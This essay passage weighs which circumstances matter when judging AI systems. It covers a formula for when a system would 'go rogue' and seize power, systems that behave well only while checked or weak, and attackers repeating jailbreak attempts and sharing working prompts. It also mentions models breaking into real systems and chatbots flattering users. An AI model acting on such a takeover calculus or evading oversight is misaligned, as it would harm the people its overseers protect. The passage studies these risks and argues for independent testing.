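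They also argue that the best solution to a problem tends to be extreme. A program might plan a bakery's spending to produce as many loaves as possible. If a pound spent on flour yields two loaves and a pound spent on ventilation yields none, the best plan is to spend nothing on ventilation. The program itself creates the extreme situation by doing its job well. They quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who explains that a system that optimises for some things will often push everything else to extreme values, and we may care about some of those other things.

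This is a strong objection to any version of the restriction that compares circumstances with today's, because a system's circumstances change as people give it more power, and it may change them itself. It is less clear how much we can learn about a future superintelligence by putting today's models under pressure. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves warn against assuming that lessons from current models will carry over, because developers may find new methods or AI systems may start redesigning themselves.

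Some of their examples, such as chatbots that flattered users or encouraged their delusions, come from everyday use, so those failures would count even if AI systems were judged only by relevantly similar circumstances. Carlsmith complains that people who treat bad behaviour in unfamiliar circumstances as evidence that a model is unsafe often fail to treat good behaviour there as evidence that it is safe.

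Carlsmith also thinks developers could make the change in circumstances less abrupt by increasing a system's abilities only while it has no dangerous options, then testing it thoroughly at that level before giving it more freedom. In his talk, he imagines a computer copy of a human brain. We might get to know the copy well and then give it an important job, but we shouldn't also give it a drug that transforms its intelligence on its first day. He concedes that the problem would be much harder if AI systems improved very suddenly.

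### Good behaviour from a weak position

Keeping a system's abilities fixed doesn't tell us how it would behave if it had a good chance of getting away with something. Carlsmith considers how much a system wants the power at stake, how satisfied it is with its best permitted option, how much it dislikes going rogue, and how much it fears failure. We can turn this into a simple rule, on which the system goes rogue if:

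*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L* + *D*

Here *p* is its chance of success, *G* is what it would gain compared with its best permitted option, *L* is what it would lose by failing, and *D* is its dislike of going rogue. Take two systems with *G* = 100 and *L* = 50, one with a weak dislike of going rogue and the other with a strong one:

| Chance of success | Expected gain | Expected loss from failure | Goes rogue if *D* = 20? | Goes rogue if *D* = 120? |
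|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 45 | No | No |
| 40% | 40 | 30 | No | No |
| 60% | 60 | 20 | Yes | No |
| 95% | 95 | 2.5 | Yes | No |

The two systems behave identically while they are weak. One goes rogue once its chance of success passes about 47%, while the other wouldn't even if it were certain to succeed. Judging them only by circumstances like those of a weak system would leave out the only circumstances in which they differ.

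Those are also the circumstances we can't safely test. In an earlier essay in the same series, Carlsmith calls this the most central challenge in giving advanced AI systems safe motives. To check directly whether a system would turn down a real chance to take over, we would have to give it one. Fewer tests are safe as systems become more capable. A system that was extremely good at manipulating people might be dangerous even to talk to.

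Carlsmith points out that we sometimes trust people in circumstances that have never arisen. For example, he can be confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, though Bob has never had one. But he presumably knows a great deal about Bob and about how friends generally behave, and nobody has comparable experience of superintelligent systems. Nobody can run a million experiments on Bob, however, whereas Carlsmith hopes that developers could use very large numbers of safe tests to learn how a system's behaviour carries over from one kind of circumstance to another.

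He also suggests that overseers could check a random sample of a system's work. If the system can't tell which cases they will check, the unchecked ones are familiar to it too. Unchecked evenings would likewise be familiar to Frank, the treasurer who steals only when he thinks he can get away with it, if his committee read the bank statement on random evenings. His good conduct would be a reason to think that random checks deter him, but not that he would leave the money alone if they stopped.

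### One failure in a million

The number of occasions on which an agent acts also affects how much a rare failure matters. If the chance of failure in each encounter is *r*, then:

expected failures = number of encounters × *r*

Suppose *r* is one in a million. A person who meets the relevant kind of situation ten times in her life can expect 0.00001 failures, which we can ignore in practice. A model that meets it a billion times can expect 1,000 failures. At ten million encounters a day, it would reach a billion in a hundred days.

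It doesn't follow that the model has a worse character than the person. A hundred million people with ten encounters each would also have a billion in total and fail about 1,000 times, yet we wouldn't call each of them dangerous. However, a company can decide whether to release one model, and nobody makes that decision about a hundred million people.

Copying also makes failures happen together. If 10,000 clerks each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of doing something disastrous today, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 1%, and it is very unlikely that many will. Suppose the clerks are replaced by 10,000 copies of one model, which will all fail if a particular piece of false news appears, and the news has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing today. The expected number of failures is 0.01 in both cases, but with the model, either none of the copies will fail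 or all of them will. A bank that could easily recover from one clerk's failure might not survive 10,000 failures at once.

These calculations leave out people who look for failures on purpose. If each attempt to provoke a model has an independent one-in-a-million chance of working, someone who makes a million attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and three million attempts raise this to 95%. A program making a hundred attempts a second could make three million in less than nine hours. An attacker who learned from near misses could be much quicker. Yudkowsky and Soares say that skilled people often find ways around a new model's rules within hours of its release.

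It would be much harder to do this to Peter, because a swindler wouldn't have time to try a million stories on him, and Peter would call the police after a few. But a model that keeps no memory of previous conversations responds to every attempt as if it were the first. An attacker can also practise on one copy and use the results on another. Once he posts the successful wording online, a failure that used to occur once in a million encounters may occur every time someone pastes it in.

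An input to a publicly available model can be very unlike ordinary conversation and still be easy to produce. Whether people have a reason to look for such inputs depends on the model's job. An image classifier that sorts holiday photographs can safely misclassify doctored pictures of gorillas, because nobody gains by doctoring them. If the same classifier looked for weapons in luggage, smugglers would have good reason to study its mistakes.

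A system can also search for ways around its own restrictions. Carlsmith discusses the worry that if a system badly wants some long-term result and we stop it from lying, it may find a way to seize power without lying. An audience member at his talk suggested that intense searching finds exactly the rare options on which slightly different values disagree, and Carlsmith agreed that this was a reason to be scared. He hopes that a system that simply rejects certain kinds of action will be less exposed to this problem, but says the rejection has to cover enough of the alternatives.

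### Different circumstances for different judgements

Joan's employer could decide which circumstances mattered by considering the purpose of his judgement. If we judge an AI system the same way, the circumstances that matter will differ between deciding whether to deploy it, describing its character, blaming it and asking whether it has moral status.

Someone deciding whether to deploy a model should count whatever is liable to happen once it is in use, weighted by how often it will happen and how much harm would result. That includes attacks and any new powers that people are likely to give the model. With some invented figures for a billion encounters:

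| Circumstance | Encounters | Failure rate | Expected failures | Harm per failure | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 998,999,000 | 1 in 10 million | 100 | £100 | £10,000 |
| Deliberate attempts to make it fail | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | £1,000 | £10 million |
| Unsupervised control of an important system | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | £50 million | £50 million |

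The last row accounts for one encounter in a million but about 83% of the expected harm. Ignoring it as too remote would be a serious mistake for a company. But the company could legitimately rule out this case by making sure the model never got such control, much as hospitals keep tired surgeons from operating by sending them home.

When we judge character, however, how often a circumstance arises matters less than what we would learn from it. If we want to know whether a model is honest or merely says what pleases people, we should look at cases where the truth is unwelcome, even if they are rare. Inputs that bypass whatever makes the model honest are less useful. Suppose that adding a string of meaningless characters to any question makes the model lie. This matters a great deal for deployment, but it may be no better evidence about the model's honesty than a drug that made Edith steal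 would be about hers. We would learn more from a bribe or a clever excuse.

We also have to keep the system itself the same when we consider other circumstances. If somebody retrains a model for a week and it starts lying, we learn how easily people can change it, not that the original was dishonest. If Zare is right that current language models lack character, calling one "honest" can only describe how it is disposed to answer.

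Blame requires considering the narrowest range of circumstances. If an AI system can deserve blame at all, which is doubtful, it deserves it for something it has done. We might consider small changes to the situation to find out why it acted, and take into account how much pressure it was under and whether it had a reasonable way out. But it isn't to blame for what it would have done in a different crisis. Concerns like those about entrapment also apply here in a milder form, since it would be unfair to leave a system with no good options and then condemn it as if it had acted freely.

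The developer's blameworthiness depends on a different set of circumstances. A developer may be at fault for a failure it could have foreseen, even one that was very unlikely in any one conversation. If its own tests revealed a one-in-a-million failure and it released the model to a billion users anyway, it can't excuse itself by saying the circumstances were remote.

To judge a system's moral status, we need circumstances that would reveal whether it has feelings or aims, regardless of how well it behaves in them. For example, we could check whether it avoids the same apparent harm in many unfamiliar forms, or whether its reports about itself change when researchers alter its internal states. The number of people who use the system is irrelevant, because a being that could suffer would matter even if only one existed and nobody ever spoke to it. If a system could suffer only in response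 to one very unusual input, we would still have a strong reason not to give it that input.

### Who chooses the circumstances

This approach lets developers judge their own products too favorably. A company can call its model a writing assistant and test only how it writes, even though customers will connect it to their bank accounts. If the model fails a test, the company can say that the test was unlike real use. Outsiders may find this hard to dispute, because the company usually knows the most about how people use the model.

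Police officers who want a conviction may set traps that are too tempting, so English courts consider whether the officers had reasonable grounds for suspicion and were properly supervised. A company selling an AI system has the opposite motive, to judge it in circumstances that are too easy, and it seems just as reasonable to let someone else check the company's choices.

For example, the company could publish its list of relevant circumstances before running the tests, and let independent evaluators add to it. This would stop the company from dismissing a circumstance as irrelevant after its model had failed there. The evaluators should choose circumstances based on what customers and attackers actually do with such models, regardless of what the company says the model is for.

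For each circumstance it leaves off the list, the company should also have to show that the circumstance can't arise, that a failure there would do little damage, or that it is too unlikely to matter even with a billion encounters and people trying to bring it about. Saying that a circumstance is unusual would not be enough, since unusual circumstances may account for most of the harm. If the company later gave the model new powers or made it more capable, it would have to revise the list and test the model again.

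Evaluators would also need to keep some tests secret. If a company trains its model on every test the model fails, the model may learn to pass those tests and little else. Carlsmith recommends keeping some attempts to provoke bad behaviour out of training, so that they still show how the model behaves in circumstances it wasn't trained on.

These safeguards would make cheating harder, but evaluators can only list circumstances they have thought of. Anthropic's earlier tests, for instance, did not include the combination of circumstances in which its models broke into real systems. Evaluators could add more surprising combinations to their lists, but they would still miss some.

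A company can't test how a model would act with a real chance to seize power without giving it one. An honest report would have to list that result as unknown. A company that doesn't know the result should try to keep the model from getting such a chance, rather than assume that it would behave as well as it does without one.
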